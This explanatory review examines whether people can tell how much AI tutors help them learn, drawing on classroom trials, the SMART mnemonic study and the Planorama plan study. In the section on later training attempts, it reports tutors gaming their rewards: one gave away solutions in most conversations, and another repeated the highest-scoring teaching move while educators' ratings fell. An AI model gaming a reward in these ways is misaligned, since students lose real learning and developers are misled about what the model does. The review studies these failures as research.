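The easier options also differed in fluency. The Harvard lecturers aimed to present the material as fluently as possible, whereas GPT-4o mini's long replies overwhelmed some instructors. Advice that arrives quickly can still be hard to take in, and then there would be little fluency to inflate perceived learning.

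Nobody tested the TeachingCoach instructors, so they could have been as wrong about how much they had learned as the physics students were. People who believe effort leads to learning may say they learned more from the assistant that made them work harder, whether or not they did. Researchers need to record perceptions and test scores in the same trial to find out how people judge AI help.

### Plain chat and guided hints in a Turkish school

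*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of nearly 1,000 mathematics students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered. Students then practised on a set of problems and took an exam without any help. Each exam problem was similar to one they had just practised.

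Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook, while others could also use one of two assistants that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT Base resembled ordinary ChatGPT, with an instruction to help the student solve the problem. GPT Tutor also had the correct solution, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. The school placed students in these classes at random, so the groups were comparable.

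An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, also reports what students believed when the researchers surveyed them at the end of each session:

| | Average practice score | Average exam score | Students' beliefs, compared with those of students without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 32% | |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% | Had not done worse on the exam or learned less |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% | Had done significantly better on the exam |

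Compared with students who had no AI, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and practically the same on the exam. Both groups were too optimistic. Students with GPT Base did not notice that they had done worse on the exam, and students with GPT Tutor thought they had done better.

The first mistake is easy to understand because the loss averaged only 5.4 percentage points, or about a fifth of one problem on a typical four-problem exam. A student could hardly notice this without knowing how they would have done after practising alone. The GPT Tutor students perceived a difference where there was none, so their mistake needs another explanation. They may have judged by their practice scores, which were more than double those of students without AI. This would resemble mistaking fluency for learning,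 since a student who solves a problem easily with hints may struggle without them.

People can also confuse what a tool tells them with what they know. The blog post *Ask LLMs to Teach You, Not Tell You* describes eight experiments by Adrian Ward on people who used Google to answer general-knowledge questions. Participants became more confident in their own memory and expected to do better on a later test, but did no better. They made this mistake less often when they had to write down an answer before searching.

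Students with GPT Base had many opportunities for such confusion, since many of their first messages about a problem only asked for the answer or repeated the question. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT Base "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. They nevertheless think its errors harmed exam results less than students' reliance on it instead of working through the problems themselves. Students with GPT Tutor increasingly sent their own attempts at an answer and spent about 13% longer using their assistant.

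Both groups were too optimistic, but their beliefs seem to rank the two assistants correctly. Students with GPT Tutor thought they had done better than those without AI, while students with GPT Base saw no difference, and the GPT Tutor students did score higher on the exam than the GPT Base students. This is encouraging for leaderboards, which only need to get the order right. However, the two groups' beliefs may not have differed significantly from each other, even though only the GPT Tutor group's beliefs differed significantly from those of the group without AI.

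GPT Tutor also required more thinking than GPT Base, so students did not simply give more credit to the assistant that made practice easiest. Unlike the Harvard students, those using GPT Tutor could see that their extra effort led to right answers.

### An AI tutor that students also found engaging

Greg Kestin and Kelly Miller, two of the researchers on the 2019 Harvard experiment, later worked with colleagues to compare an active class with an AI tutor (*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, 2024). They considered this a demanding comparison because active classes already teach more than lectures. Over two weeks, physics students had one lesson at home with the tutor and another in an active class. One group started with the tutor and the other in class, and then they swapped. Students took a test before and after each lesson.

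Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the tutor guided students through activities written by experts and relied on prepared step-by-step solutions. According to *Ask LLMs to Teach You, Not Tell You*, there were 194 students, and their median time was 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 minutes in class. A chart in the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) shows an average score after the lesson of 4.4 with the tutor and 3.6 after class.

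The published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, reports that students learned significantly more with the tutor and also felt more engaged and motivated. But feeling engaged and motivated is different from feeling that one has learned, so the trial is better evidence that good teaching can also be pleasant than that students can tell when they are learning.

Both the tutor and the active class made students work, so neither had the unfair advantage that a smooth lecture had in 2019. Studying alone with the tutor may also have spared students some of the frustrations of active classes. In the 2019 interviews, many students had complained about interruptions when the class moved from group work to the instructor's feedback. Students using the tutor could go at their own pace and get feedback on their own answers. However, they also worked at home, so the results do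 not show whether they found the private tutor or the home setting more engaging.

### Higher scores but no greater sense of knowing

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a more recent trial, in which students gained from AI without rating their knowledge any higher. The researchers recruited 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, a US liberal arts college. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay on it. The researchers chose at random which students could use ChatGPT and other generative AI. The rest could use only sources such as web searches and Wikipedia.

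Students rated their knowledge of the topic from 0 to 10 and then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, they took a ten-question test and wrote another essay, again without help:

| | Before studying | Straight after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated knowledge without AI (0–10) | 1.56 | 4.79 | 3.83 |
| Difference with access to AI | | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Test score without AI | 30.6% | 56.3% | 49.5% |
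| Difference with access to AI | | +6.7 points | +5.1 points |

Access to AI raised scores on both tests by 0.27 standard deviations but made no detectable difference to self-rated knowledge. The AI group broke the rules more often during the first test, for example by looking things up. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most about a third of the gain on that test.

Students' ratings followed the larger changes. Among those without AI, self-rated knowledge tripled after studying and fell during the following week, as did the proportion of correct answers. The extra gain from AI was much smaller. If ratings had risen in proportion to test scores, this gain would have added about 0.8 points to the AI group's average rating. But it amounted to only a third of a question on a five-question test, which an individual student could easily miss. People may be able to feel that they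 have gone from knowing almost nothing about CRISPR to knowing something, without being able to feel the difference between two ways of studying it.

The AI group also enjoyed the task more, by 0.66 points on a ten-point scale. A strong halo effect should also have raised their self-rated knowledge, which stayed the same. In this study, enjoyment ratings would have identified the better condition when self-rated knowledge would not. However, the students were not comparing assistants, so this result does not justify using enjoyment as a measure of learning in general.

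### Estimating what AI added

After the second test, Contractor and Reyes also asked students to estimate how many questions they had answered correctly and how many they would have answered correctly in the other group. The difference between the two estimates shows how much students thought AI had helped, or would have helped, separately from their overall knowledge.

Students with access to AI estimated a gain of 3.8 percentage points, close to the measured gain of 5.1. Those without access thought AI would have added 25.2 points, or two and a half questions out of ten. Using AI for this topic, or at least having the chance to, seems to have made expectations more realistic. General familiarity with AI probably doesn't explain the difference, since almost all the students already had some experience of it.

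The first group's accuracy is impressive because both groups judged their own scores poorly, estimating on average that they had answered about 37% of the questions correctly when the true figure was 51%. If a student makes the same error in both estimates, subtracting one from the other cancels it. Asking people directly what AI added may therefore work better than asking how much they know.

However, although the average estimate was accurate, individual students' estimates may not have been. Many of those with access to AI estimated no effect, while others estimated a gain of a question or more. The measured gain is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 9.6 points. The same students estimated that AI had helped other people by an average of 10.6 points, about twice the measured effect.

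They may also have been right partly because they tended to believe AI was helpful, and in this trial it was. The Turkish students were optimistic too, but AI gave them no lasting benefit. Contractor and Reyes reviewed 22 estimates from 13 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, with large differences between settings. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes one trial in which guided use of AI raised scores by 0.86 standard deviations while unguided use had almost no effect. In another, with students learning Esperanto at the University of Nottingham, neither guided nor unguided use of ChatGPT had a detectable effect on learning. Someone who always expected a modest benefit would therefore seem to judge their learning well in some of these trials and badly in others.

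The groups of Middlebury students who gained most from AI also tended to think they had gained most. This suggests that the match between students' beliefs and their measured gains was not just luck. If every group had been equally optimistic, this pattern would not have appeared, although the measured gains for small groups are very uncertain.

Experience does not always correct people's estimates. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Becker and colleagues in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster. After using the tools, they still believed they had worked about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The study measured speed rather than learning, but the programmers faced the same difficulty as the students, because they could not see how long the same task would have taken without AI.

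### Chat or web search

In the Middlebury trial, students in one group could use both search and AI. *Search or Chat?* (Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, 2026) compared the two. Its 194 participants each read up on a familiar debate, such as whether schools should require uniforms or whether bottled water should be banned, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Before and after reading, they listed arguments for and against and explained their own position.

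| Average | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived learning (1–5) | 3.88 | 3.85 |
| New arguments listed afterwards | 2.58 | 2.77 |
| Critical reasoning (0–4) | 2.85 | 2.82 |
| Time spent | 5 min 29 s | 7 min 59 s |

Participants rated how far they had "learned something new or increased [their] understanding". Their average ratings were nearly the same for both tools, as were the number of new arguments and the quality of their reasoning. Chatbot users spent almost 50% longer on the task but did not report learning more. They may have needed the extra time to read long replies.

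The two kinds of measure agree here only in that neither shows a clear difference between the tools. This would also happen if the tools were equally good and perceived learning had nothing to do with actual learning. The researchers planned the study to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, so they would more likely than not have missed a difference in learning as small as the one at Middlebury.

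Counting arguments is also an uncertain way to measure learning. The researchers had planned to subtract the number of arguments each person listed beforehand from the number listed afterwards. But most people did not repeat their earlier arguments, so the researchers counted only new ones. Someone who already knew an argument but left it off the first list would therefore appear to have learned it. This could happen often on subjects as familiar as school uniforms. Perceived learning may have a similar problem, since reading a familiar argument put neatly can feel like learning something.

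Other experiments have found a difference between the tools. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen cite work by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, in which people who learned from language-model summaries developed shallower knowledge than people who searched the web. The results at Middlebury and in *Search or Chat?* may depend on the kind of knowledge the researchers measured, because a person can list several arguments or pass a short test without being able to give good advice on the subject.

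### When perceptions followed the tests

Perceived learning matched test scores most closely when people had learned a great deal in a short time. The Middlebury students knew that they understood more after half an hour's study, and that they had forgotten some of it a week later. Their ratings were much less informative about whether AI had helped, which is harder to judge. To compare two assistants, a person has to imagine how much they would have learned from the one they didn't use, or use both and keep track of what they learned from each.

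Students misjudged their learning most when one option felt better for reasons unrelated to how much it taught. At Harvard, the lecture was smooth, while the active class made students aware of their mistakes. In Turkey, help from an AI raised practice scores but not exam scores. Students could reasonably have taken ease or success as a sign of learning, since both often accompany understanding, but a teaching method can increase them without increasing understanding.

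If people can only faintly sense which assistant taught them more, a leaderboard that combines thousands of their answers could still rank the better one first. Collecting more answers does not help when most people are misled in the same direction. If ten thousand students had attended the Harvard classes and voted for the one that taught them more, the lecture would probably have won by a margin too large to be chance.

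The direction of the error may also change with experience. The Harvard students had little experience of classes that relied so heavily on group problem-solving, and they gave their ratings before seeing any test results. Someone who uses the same assistant for a whole course receives marks along the way and can notice that the easy sessions did not help much in the exam. Their judgement of the assistant may be more reliable at the end of the course than after the first session, unless they rely on it so heavily that they never find out what they can do alone.

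## Vocabulary mnemonics: student ratings and speed of learning

To train an assistant to teach, a developer needs to know which answer in each of hundreds or thousands of pairs helps people learn more. Asking people is much quicker than testing them, but students in several of the trials above misjudged what had helped them. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes SMART, a language model that writes memory aids for vocabulary. The researchers trained it on what students said about these aids and on how quickly students learned with them, which they believe is the first attempt in education to train a language model on both kinds of evidence. They found that the two hardly agreed.

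### Three signals from one flashcard app

A keyword mnemonic links a difficult word to a simpler one that sounds like it. To remember that "benevolent" means kind, a student might think of "benefit" and picture a boss who gives employees benefits. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2 70B, a larger version of the model behind TeachingCoach, on 889 mnemonics that users of a public website had written. This early version of SMART then wrote pairs of mnemonics for words that often appear on the GRE.

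For three months, 45 students studied these words in a flashcard app, typing a definition for each. After a wrong answer, the app showed one of the word's two mnemonics and kept the card in the pile until the student got it right. This produced three signals:

- **Rating:** after a wrong answer, the student rated the mnemonic on the screen from 1 to 5.
- **Choice:** after a right answer, the student saw both mnemonics and picked the one that would help them learn best, or marked them equal.
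- **Attempts:** the app counted how many tries the student needed to get the word right with the mnemonic.

Take an invented word, "brontal", meaning clumsy. Mnemonic A links it to a brontosaurus blundering around a kitchen, and mnemonic B to a clumsy person walking into a front door. Four students get the word wrong, and the app shows A to two of them and B to the other two. Once they have learned the word, all four compare the mnemonics:

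| | Mnemonic A | Mnemonic B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 4 and 5 | 3 and 3 | A |
| Choices | 3 students | 1 student | A |
| Attempts needed | 2 and 3 | 1 and 1 | B |

Balepur and colleagues call the ratings and choices *expressed preferences* and the number of attempts students needed to learn a word *observed preferences*. These terms can mislead, because neither measure is clearly a preference. The question in the app was which mnemonic would help students learn, so their choices were closer to predictions about learning than to statements of what they liked, and the number of attempts measures how quickly they learned.

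### Did students know which mnemonics worked?

The students gave 2,684 of these judgements and learning records. For each pair of mnemonics, the researchers worked out which one each signal favoured, then checked how often two signals favoured the same one, leaving out ties. The intervals below are a recalculation from their figures:

| Signals compared | Pairs | Same mnemonic favoured | 95% interval |
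|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and rating | 80 | 54 (67.5%) | 57% to 77% |
| Rating and attempts | 73 | 37 (50.7%) | 39% to 62% |
| Choice and attempts | 59 | 24 (40.7%) | 29% to 53% |

The labels A and B were arbitrary, so two unrelated signals should agree about half the time. Choices and ratings agreed in 54 of 80 pairs, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 300 tries. Ratings and attempts agreed in 37 of 73 pairs, almost exactly half. The 40.7% is only weak evidence that students tended to choose the less effective mnemonic, because a split at least that uneven in 59 pairs would occur by chance about 19% of the time.

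The researchers conclude that what students think helps them differs from what does help them. A more cautious conclusion is that students' opinions did not detectably predict how fast they learned. Opinions may still have been slightly better than guessing, because both intervals extend above 50%.

The researchers also compared each student's rating of a mnemonic with the number of attempts that student needed to learn the word. If students could predict their own learning, higher ratings should go with fewer attempts, and the correlation should be well below zero. It was −0.06, or almost no relationship. However, this comparison mixes easy and hard words, and a hard word may take several attempts even with a good mnemonic. The number of attempts also varied little, because even the slower mnemonic in a pair typically took only two.

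The number of attempts students need is also an unreliable measure of learning. The app recorded an average of 3.5 learning results per pair, or fewer than two per mnemonic, and different students used A and B. Suppose students have an 80% chance of recalling a word at each attempt with A and a 60% chance with B. With two students using each mnemonic, those using A would need fewer attempts in only about 76% of untied pairs. If the chances were 75% and 65%, the figure would be about 64%. Even students who always knew which mnemonic was better would then seem to be wrong in a quarter to a third of pairs. The low agreement could therefore come from poor judgement, a noisy measure of learning, or both.

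The app also asked students to choose a mnemonic only after they had answered correctly. Some may have already known the word and had to guess which mnemonic would help someone who didn't.

### Combining opinions and attempts

Although the aim was to help students learn, the researchers trained SMART on stated judgements as well as attempts, because an offensive mnemonic can be memorable. One of SMART's early mnemonics linked "obtuse" to "abuse" and suggested that people who suffer abuse are slow to understand. It received the lowest rating and no votes, but the student who studied with it learned the word in one attempt.

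One student's result does not show that the mnemonic worked well, but the worry is reasonable, and the researchers cite earlier findings that bizarre mnemonics can aid memory. A separate check for offensive content would also address this worry, whereas mixing ratings into the training target penalises mnemonics that are merely dull as well as offensive ones.

To combine the signals, the researchers used a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of possible values for an unknown quantity and narrows it as data come in. Here the unknown quantity is each mnemonic's effectiveness, *θ*, a number between 0 and 1. The model assumes that *θ* influences all three signals. For attempts, it sets a student's chance *q* of recalling the word on each try, and from that the chance of first succeeding on attempt *t*:

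$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\theta + b)}} \qquad P(\text{first success on attempt } t) = (1-q)^{t-1}q$$

If *q* is 0.8, 80% of students succeed on the first attempt and another 16% on the second. The number *a* determines how strongly effectiveness affects speed, and *b* sets the general level of speed. Both are the same for every mnemonic, and the computer estimates them from the data. Ratings and choices have similar formulas with their own versions of *a* and *b*, and choices also follow a Bradley–Terry model that allows ties.

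The computer then finds the values of *θ* that best fit all the ratings, choices and attempts together. For "brontal", the ratings and choices would raise A's estimate, and the attempts would raise B's. In each training pair, the mnemonic with the higher estimate is the chosen answer and the other is the rejected one. The researchers used 477 such pairs to train SMART further with direct preference optimisation.

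This model assumes that one underlying quality drives all three signals, although the researchers had found that attempts were largely unrelated to the other two. A signal that doesn't fit the others will tend to have a small estimated *a*, and therefore little influence. Choices also outnumbered the other signals, with 1,693 choices compared with 602 learning results and 389 ratings. In the main data, the combined label nearly always matched the students' majority choice, so the learning results could change the label mainly where the vote was tied or missing.

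### What the training gained

The researchers had GPT-4 compare mnemonics from different versions of SMART for 500 new words. A version won only if GPT-4 chose its mnemonic regardless of which one came first:

| Versions compared | First wins | Tie | Second wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on combined labels, against fine-tuned only | 29% | 53% | 18% |
| Trained on choices alone, against fine-tuned only | 24% | 58% | 18% |
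| Trained on combined labels, against choices alone | 28% | 54% | 18% |

Training on the combined labels produced a modest improvement and beat training on choices alone, seemingly because it used more data. Training on choices meant discarding ties, which left 348 pairs. The combined labels added 117 tied pairs and 12 with no usable vote. When the researchers trained two versions on the same pairs, one with each kind of label, neither was clearly better (19% against 21%), even though the labels differed in a fifth of the pairs.

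The extra labels were probably better than random. Among pairs that students had judged equal, GPT-4 chose the mnemonic with the higher estimated effectiveness 40% of the time and the other 29% of the time. But both ratings and attempts helped break these ties, so the gain cannot be attributed to the learning results alone.

GPT-4's judgements were also about quality, and students' opinions of quality had not matched how fast they learned. Two mnemonic researchers rated SMART's explanations about as clear as GPT-4's and about as good at linking the keyword to the vocabulary word, but harder to picture. A professional writer did better than both models. No new students studied with the final version of SMART, so nobody knows whether the training made words easier to learn.

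The original learning results covered only recall within a study session. A mnemonic that works within two minutes may be useless a week later, and the app did not measure later recall. A mnemonic is also a single short text, whereas a tutor can notice a mistake and change its approach. Newer models may write better mnemonics than LLaMA-2 without this training, but developers would still have to decide which signal to train on. The same group later studied a similar problem with step-by-step plans.

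### Later attempts to train on learning

Most later researchers have replaced real learners with simulated ones, which can take thousands of lessons overnight. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of AI tutoring. Fifteen of the studies trained or otherwise optimised a tutor and ten measured human learning, but only one tested whether learning lasted or carried over to new material.

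The closest successor to SMART's combined label is in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025). For each point in a mathematics lesson, the researchers collected several possible tutor replies and scored each one:

$$\text{score} = \lambda \times \text{predicted chance of a correct answer} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{teaching quality}$$

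One model predicted whether the student would answer the tutor's next question correctly, GPT-4o rated the teaching, and *λ* set the relative weight of the two scores. With equal weights, a small model trained by direct preference optimisation raised the predicted chance of a correct answer to 65%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and the two had almost the same teaching score. But a tutor can also raise this chance by asking easier questions. In one example, the trained tutor asked for 50 divided by 2, while GPT-4o asked the student to recalculate a total profit. Smaller steps may be good teaching, but a correct answer to an easy question is weak evidence of learning.

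In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) rewarded a tutor when a simulated student could solve the problem after the lesson. The student could still see the conversation, so the tutor could earn the reward by stating the answer. With no penalty for poor teaching, it gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations. A strong penalty cut this to 5.4%, but the student's improvement also fell, from 36 percentage points to 21.

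A stricter test did not solve the problem by itself. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), the simulated student had to solve a new version of the problem with the tutor's messages hidden, so that only the student's own words remained. The reward was the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{success rate after} - \text{success rate before}}{1 - \text{success rate before}}$$

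A rise from 40% to 55% is a gain of 0.25. A tutor trained mainly on this reward still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. When Macina and colleagues withheld the reward from any conversation in which the tutor made an error or gave away the solution, the figure fell to 31%. The average gain was almost the same either way (0.23 and 0.25), so the learning reward alone did little to reduce how often the tutor gave away solutions. They trained each version only once, but the result supports treating some requirements as conditions to meet instead of combining everything into one score. For SMART, that would mean rejecting offensive mnemonics first and ranking the rest by how well students learn from them.

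Training on a score for good teaching also has risks. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, trained a model on a measure of how well each teaching decision suited the student. On the cases the training was meant to correct, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.42, but educators' ratings fell from 4.46 to 3.03. The model had learned to repeat the highest-scoring decision throughout a lesson, which the measure did not penalise.

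Simulated students can be made more realistic by training them on the records of individual learners. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this and used one of the simulated students to train a chess tutor. Experts rated this tutor above one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student, but the study did not test whether anyone's chess improved.

Two projects used data from real students but did not train the tutor's replies on their test results. In *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), a program chose between sets of teaching instructions for a chatbot and updated its choices based on conversations with Dutch high-school students. Few students did exercises afterwards, so the program relied on a language model's score for each conversation. The researchers found no significant improvement in learning outcomes across 359 students.

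*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more success in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All 770 students in the analysis had the same chatbot. For a random half, an algorithm estimated each student's progress from their code and conversations and used the estimate to choose the next practice problem. The other half followed a fixed sequence of problems. The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI. The algorithm only had to choose among four levels of difficulty, which probably takes far less data than learning to write a good reply.

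## Problem-solving plans: the preferred and the useful

The team that trained SMART had fewer than two learning results for each mnemonic, so it was often unclear which of two mnemonics worked better. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur and colleagues, much the same group, studied step-by-step plans for solving problems and recorded eight or nine attempts per plan on average. They found that the plan most people expected to help was the more useful one in only slightly more than half of the pairs. A plan was more useful if people solved the problem more accurately and quickly with it in front of them.

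### Choosing one plan and following another

The researchers built a website, Planorama, where 126 people worked on 300 questions. Half were maths word problems, and half were trivia questions that require several facts, such as who built the castle named after the city where a certain botanist studied. Without a plan, GPT-4o had answered all the questions incorrectly. Four language models wrote the plans, two for each question. The researchers instructed them to vary the strategy and the number of steps and not to reveal the answer.

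In each round, a person saw a question with both plans and picked the plan they thought would help them solve it more accurately and quickly, or called a tie. The website then showed them one of the two plans step by step, chosen at random regardless of their pick. They had three minutes to answer and could use a calculator for maths or a Wikipedia search for trivia. The website recorded whether their first answer was right and how long they took. The 12 people who did best on accuracy and speed each won $50, so participants had a reason to care which plan worked. They made 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts.

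Random assignment avoids two problems that would have arisen if everyone had followed the plan they picked. Strong problem-solvers might have tended to pick plan A, which would then have had better results even if both plans were equally good. Also, nobody would have used a plan they rejected, so the researchers could not have checked whether it would have helped them just as much.

The randomisation had one gap, because people could write their own plan instead of following the one they received, and the researchers excluded those attempts. If people abandoned bad plans more often than good ones, those who stuck with a bad plan may have been the ones who could cope with it, which would make bad plans look better than they were.

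### Turning accuracy and time into one score

Nobody could try both plans on the same question, because they would know the answer after the first. Each plan in a pair therefore had different users, and with eight or nine attempts per plan, one plan could easily get stronger users by chance. The researchers corrected for this with *item response theory*, a method that testing organisations use for exams such as the GRE. It uses everyone's answers to estimate how skilled each person is and how difficult each question is.

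Balepur and colleagues treated each combination of a question and a plan as one exam question. The chance that person *j* gets combination *i* right at the first try depends on the gap between the person's skill, *θ*, and the combination's difficulty, *β*:

$$P(\text{right first time}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

The number *γ* sets how sharply the chance rises with skill. The formula has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry model, with a person's skill competing against a difficulty instead of one assistant competing against another. A similar formula covers the time people take when they answer correctly:

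$$\log(\text{time}) = \text{base} + \gamma_i(\beta_i - \theta_j) + \text{random variation}$$

Accuracy and time use separately rescaled versions of *β* and *γ*, but both versions of *β* depend on a single underlying difficulty for each combination. A computer finds the values that best fit all the attempts together. Both plans in a pair address the same question, so the plan with the lower difficulty is more useful.

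For example, suppose *γ* is 1, plan A has a difficulty of 0 and plan B has a difficulty of 1. A person with a skill of 0 has a 50% chance of success with A and 27% with B. A person with a skill of 1 has a 73% chance with A and 50% with B. If only people with a skill of 0 happened to get A and only people with a skill of 1 happened to get B, both plans would have a success rate of about 50%. But B's users would have done better on other questions, so the method would still rate A as more useful.

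The researchers also ranked the plans by accuracy alone, by time alone and by simple averages. People's choices predicted usefulness poorly under each of these rankings, so the result does not depend on this particular model.

### How often people picked the more useful plan

The researchers compared several ways of predicting which plan in a pair was more useful, counting a tie as half right. GPT-4o judged which plan would help a person more, and it also followed the plans itself, using similar tools. Six reward models, all highly ranked on a standard benchmark, scored the plans too. The figures for the reward models are averages calculated from the published results:

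| Plan favoured by | Matched the more useful plan: maths | Matched the more useful plan: trivia | Matched people's choice: maths | Matched people's choice: trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | 52.0% | 55.7% | | |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% | 67.3% | 68.7% |
| Six reward models, on average | 56.0% | 51.9% | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o's own results | 57.3% | 62.7% | 55.3% | 49.0% |

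These figures and the researchers' count of 129 misjudged pairs imply that most people chose the more useful plan in 152 pairs and the less useful one in 129, and that people were evenly split in 19. Excluding ties, most people chose the more useful plan in 54% of pairs (95% interval 48% to 60%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who trained a model on these choices would reward the less useful plan in nearly half of the pairs.

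Balepur and colleagues conclude that the assumption that preferences reflect helpfulness "completely fails" for these plans. The data are also consistent with people having a weak ability to tell which plan is better, partly because the usefulness scores are noisy, as the learning results for mnemonics were. With nine attempts each, a plan that works first time in 75% of attempts would outscore one that does so in 60% only about three times in four. If the scores were right about which plan was better that often, an agreement of 54% would mean that people picked the better plan about 58% of the time, and the top of the interval would correspond to about 70%.

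The researchers argue that the plans clearly differed in usefulness, because the better plan in each pair had significantly better results. But they had used those same results to decide which plan was better, which would produce a gap even between two identical plans. The 62.7% match for GPT-4o's own results on trivia is better evidence. Chance would produce a match that far from 50% only about once in 400 tries, so the trivia scores seem to contain real information, although this was the highest of the 18 such figures in the study.

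GPT-4o judged usefulness slightly better than people did (57.5% against 53.8% over all 300 pairs). The researchers suggest that outsiders who do not have to do the task may be less biased. The difference is 11 pairs, which is too few to show this.

### What the reward models favoured

Developers train most reward models on people's choices, so these models should probably predict choices better than usefulness. All six did so in trivia, where they matched people's choices in 60% to 66% of pairs but the more useful plan in only 51% to 53%. In maths, their average accuracy was almost the same for both, and only two of the six predicted choices better. The researchers' warning that models trained on such rewards may only *look* helpful is therefore much better supported in trivia than in maths. The six reward models also agreed with one another in 73% to 91% of pairs, so their results are not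 independent evidence.

The reward models were worse than guessing at predicting which plan would help GPT-4o, favouring the plan it did worse with in 57% to 65% of pairs. This matters to anyone who uses a reward model to choose plans for an AI agent to carry out.

### Did people at least know what suited them?

A majority vote can hide individual differences. If short plans suit some people and detailed plans suit others, each person might choose well for themselves even though the majority is often wrong about which plan works better on average. Developers could then solve the problem by learning each user's preferences separately.

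Plans were assigned at random, so the researchers could test whether people did better with the plan they had picked than with the other one. On average, they were about as accurate and as fast either way. A small advantage could have gone unnoticed, but developers have little reason to expect personalised preferences to fix the mismatch between the plans people prefer and the plans that help them. People picked a plan for the same question they were about to solve, moments before using one, so their failure to pick the more useful plan was not due to judging someone else's problem.

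### Features that attract people and features that help

To find out what drew people to a plan, the researchers measured five simple features of each. They then tested whether the differences between the two plans in a pair predicted the difference in votes or in usefulness. A dash in this table means that they found no clear link:

| Feature | Votes: maths | Usefulness: maths | Votes: trivia | Usefulness: trivia |
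|---|---|---|---|---|
| More steps | Lower | – | Lower | Lower |
| More words per step | Lower | – | Lower | Lower |
| More overlap with the question's wording | – | – | Higher | – |
| More varied vocabulary | Lower | – | – | – |
| Easier to read | – | – | – | Lower |
| Adjusted R² | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Adjusted R² is the share of the variation that the features account for, corrected for the number of features. It can fall slightly below zero when the features predict nothing. Together, the five features accounted for only 12% to 14% of the variation in votes and almost none of the variation in usefulness. Some of this difference may come from noise, because the usefulness scores contain a lot of random variation, which no set of features can predict.

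The clearest pattern is that people preferred short plans. Each extra step was associated with a drop of about 12 percentage points in a plan's lead over its rival in maths, and 8 points in trivia. Arena's voters, by contrast, tended to favour longer answers. People using the plans had to carry out each step themselves, and they were under time pressure.

Balepur and colleagues describe brevity as a surface feature that biases people, but in trivia shorter plans also worked better, so brevity was a sensible thing to look for. The AI judges (GPT-4o and the reward models, taken together) favoured trivia plans with more steps, while both people and GPT-4o did better with fewer. This may help explain why the reward models predicted usefulness so poorly in trivia. Trivia plans that shared more words with the question also won votes, but this overlap had no clear link with usefulness, so it is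 harder to defend as a guide.

### A plan that most people misjudged

One maths question was about a basketball player who scored 345 points in 15 games. In each game she made 4 free throws, worth 1 point each, and 5 two-pointers. People had to work out how many three-pointers she averaged per game.

The first plan used totals for all 15 games. Free throws account for 4 × 15 = 60 points and two-pointers for 5 × 2 × 15 = 150, which leaves 135 of the 345 points. Those 135 points came from 45 three-pointers, or 3 per game. The second plan used points per game. The player averaged 345 / 15 = 23 points, with 4 from free throws and 10 from two-pointers. The remaining 9 points came from 3 three-pointers.

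Both plans are correct, and most people picked the first. But only 30% of those who followed it got the answer right on their first try, while everyone who followed the second did. The researchers suspect that people picked the first plan because they had learned to add everything up before dividing. The second plan keeps the numbers small after one division, which leaves fewer chances to make a mistake, but this advantage is easy to miss until you do the sums.

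Some flaws were impossible to foresee. One trivia question asked which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand cricket team. People picked a plan that tried to answer it with a single search, but when one person ran that search, the tool led to an irrelevant page. A plan with two smaller searches worked every time. The first plan might have been more useful with a different search tool, so a plan's usefulness depends partly on the tools people have.

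The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts by people and by GPT-4o with the 25 least useful plans. Most failures came from mistakes in carrying out a correct step. For example, one person had to multiply by the number of letters in "Jessica" and counted six instead of seven. Balepur and colleagues infer that checking plans for correctness would not be enough to make them helpful.

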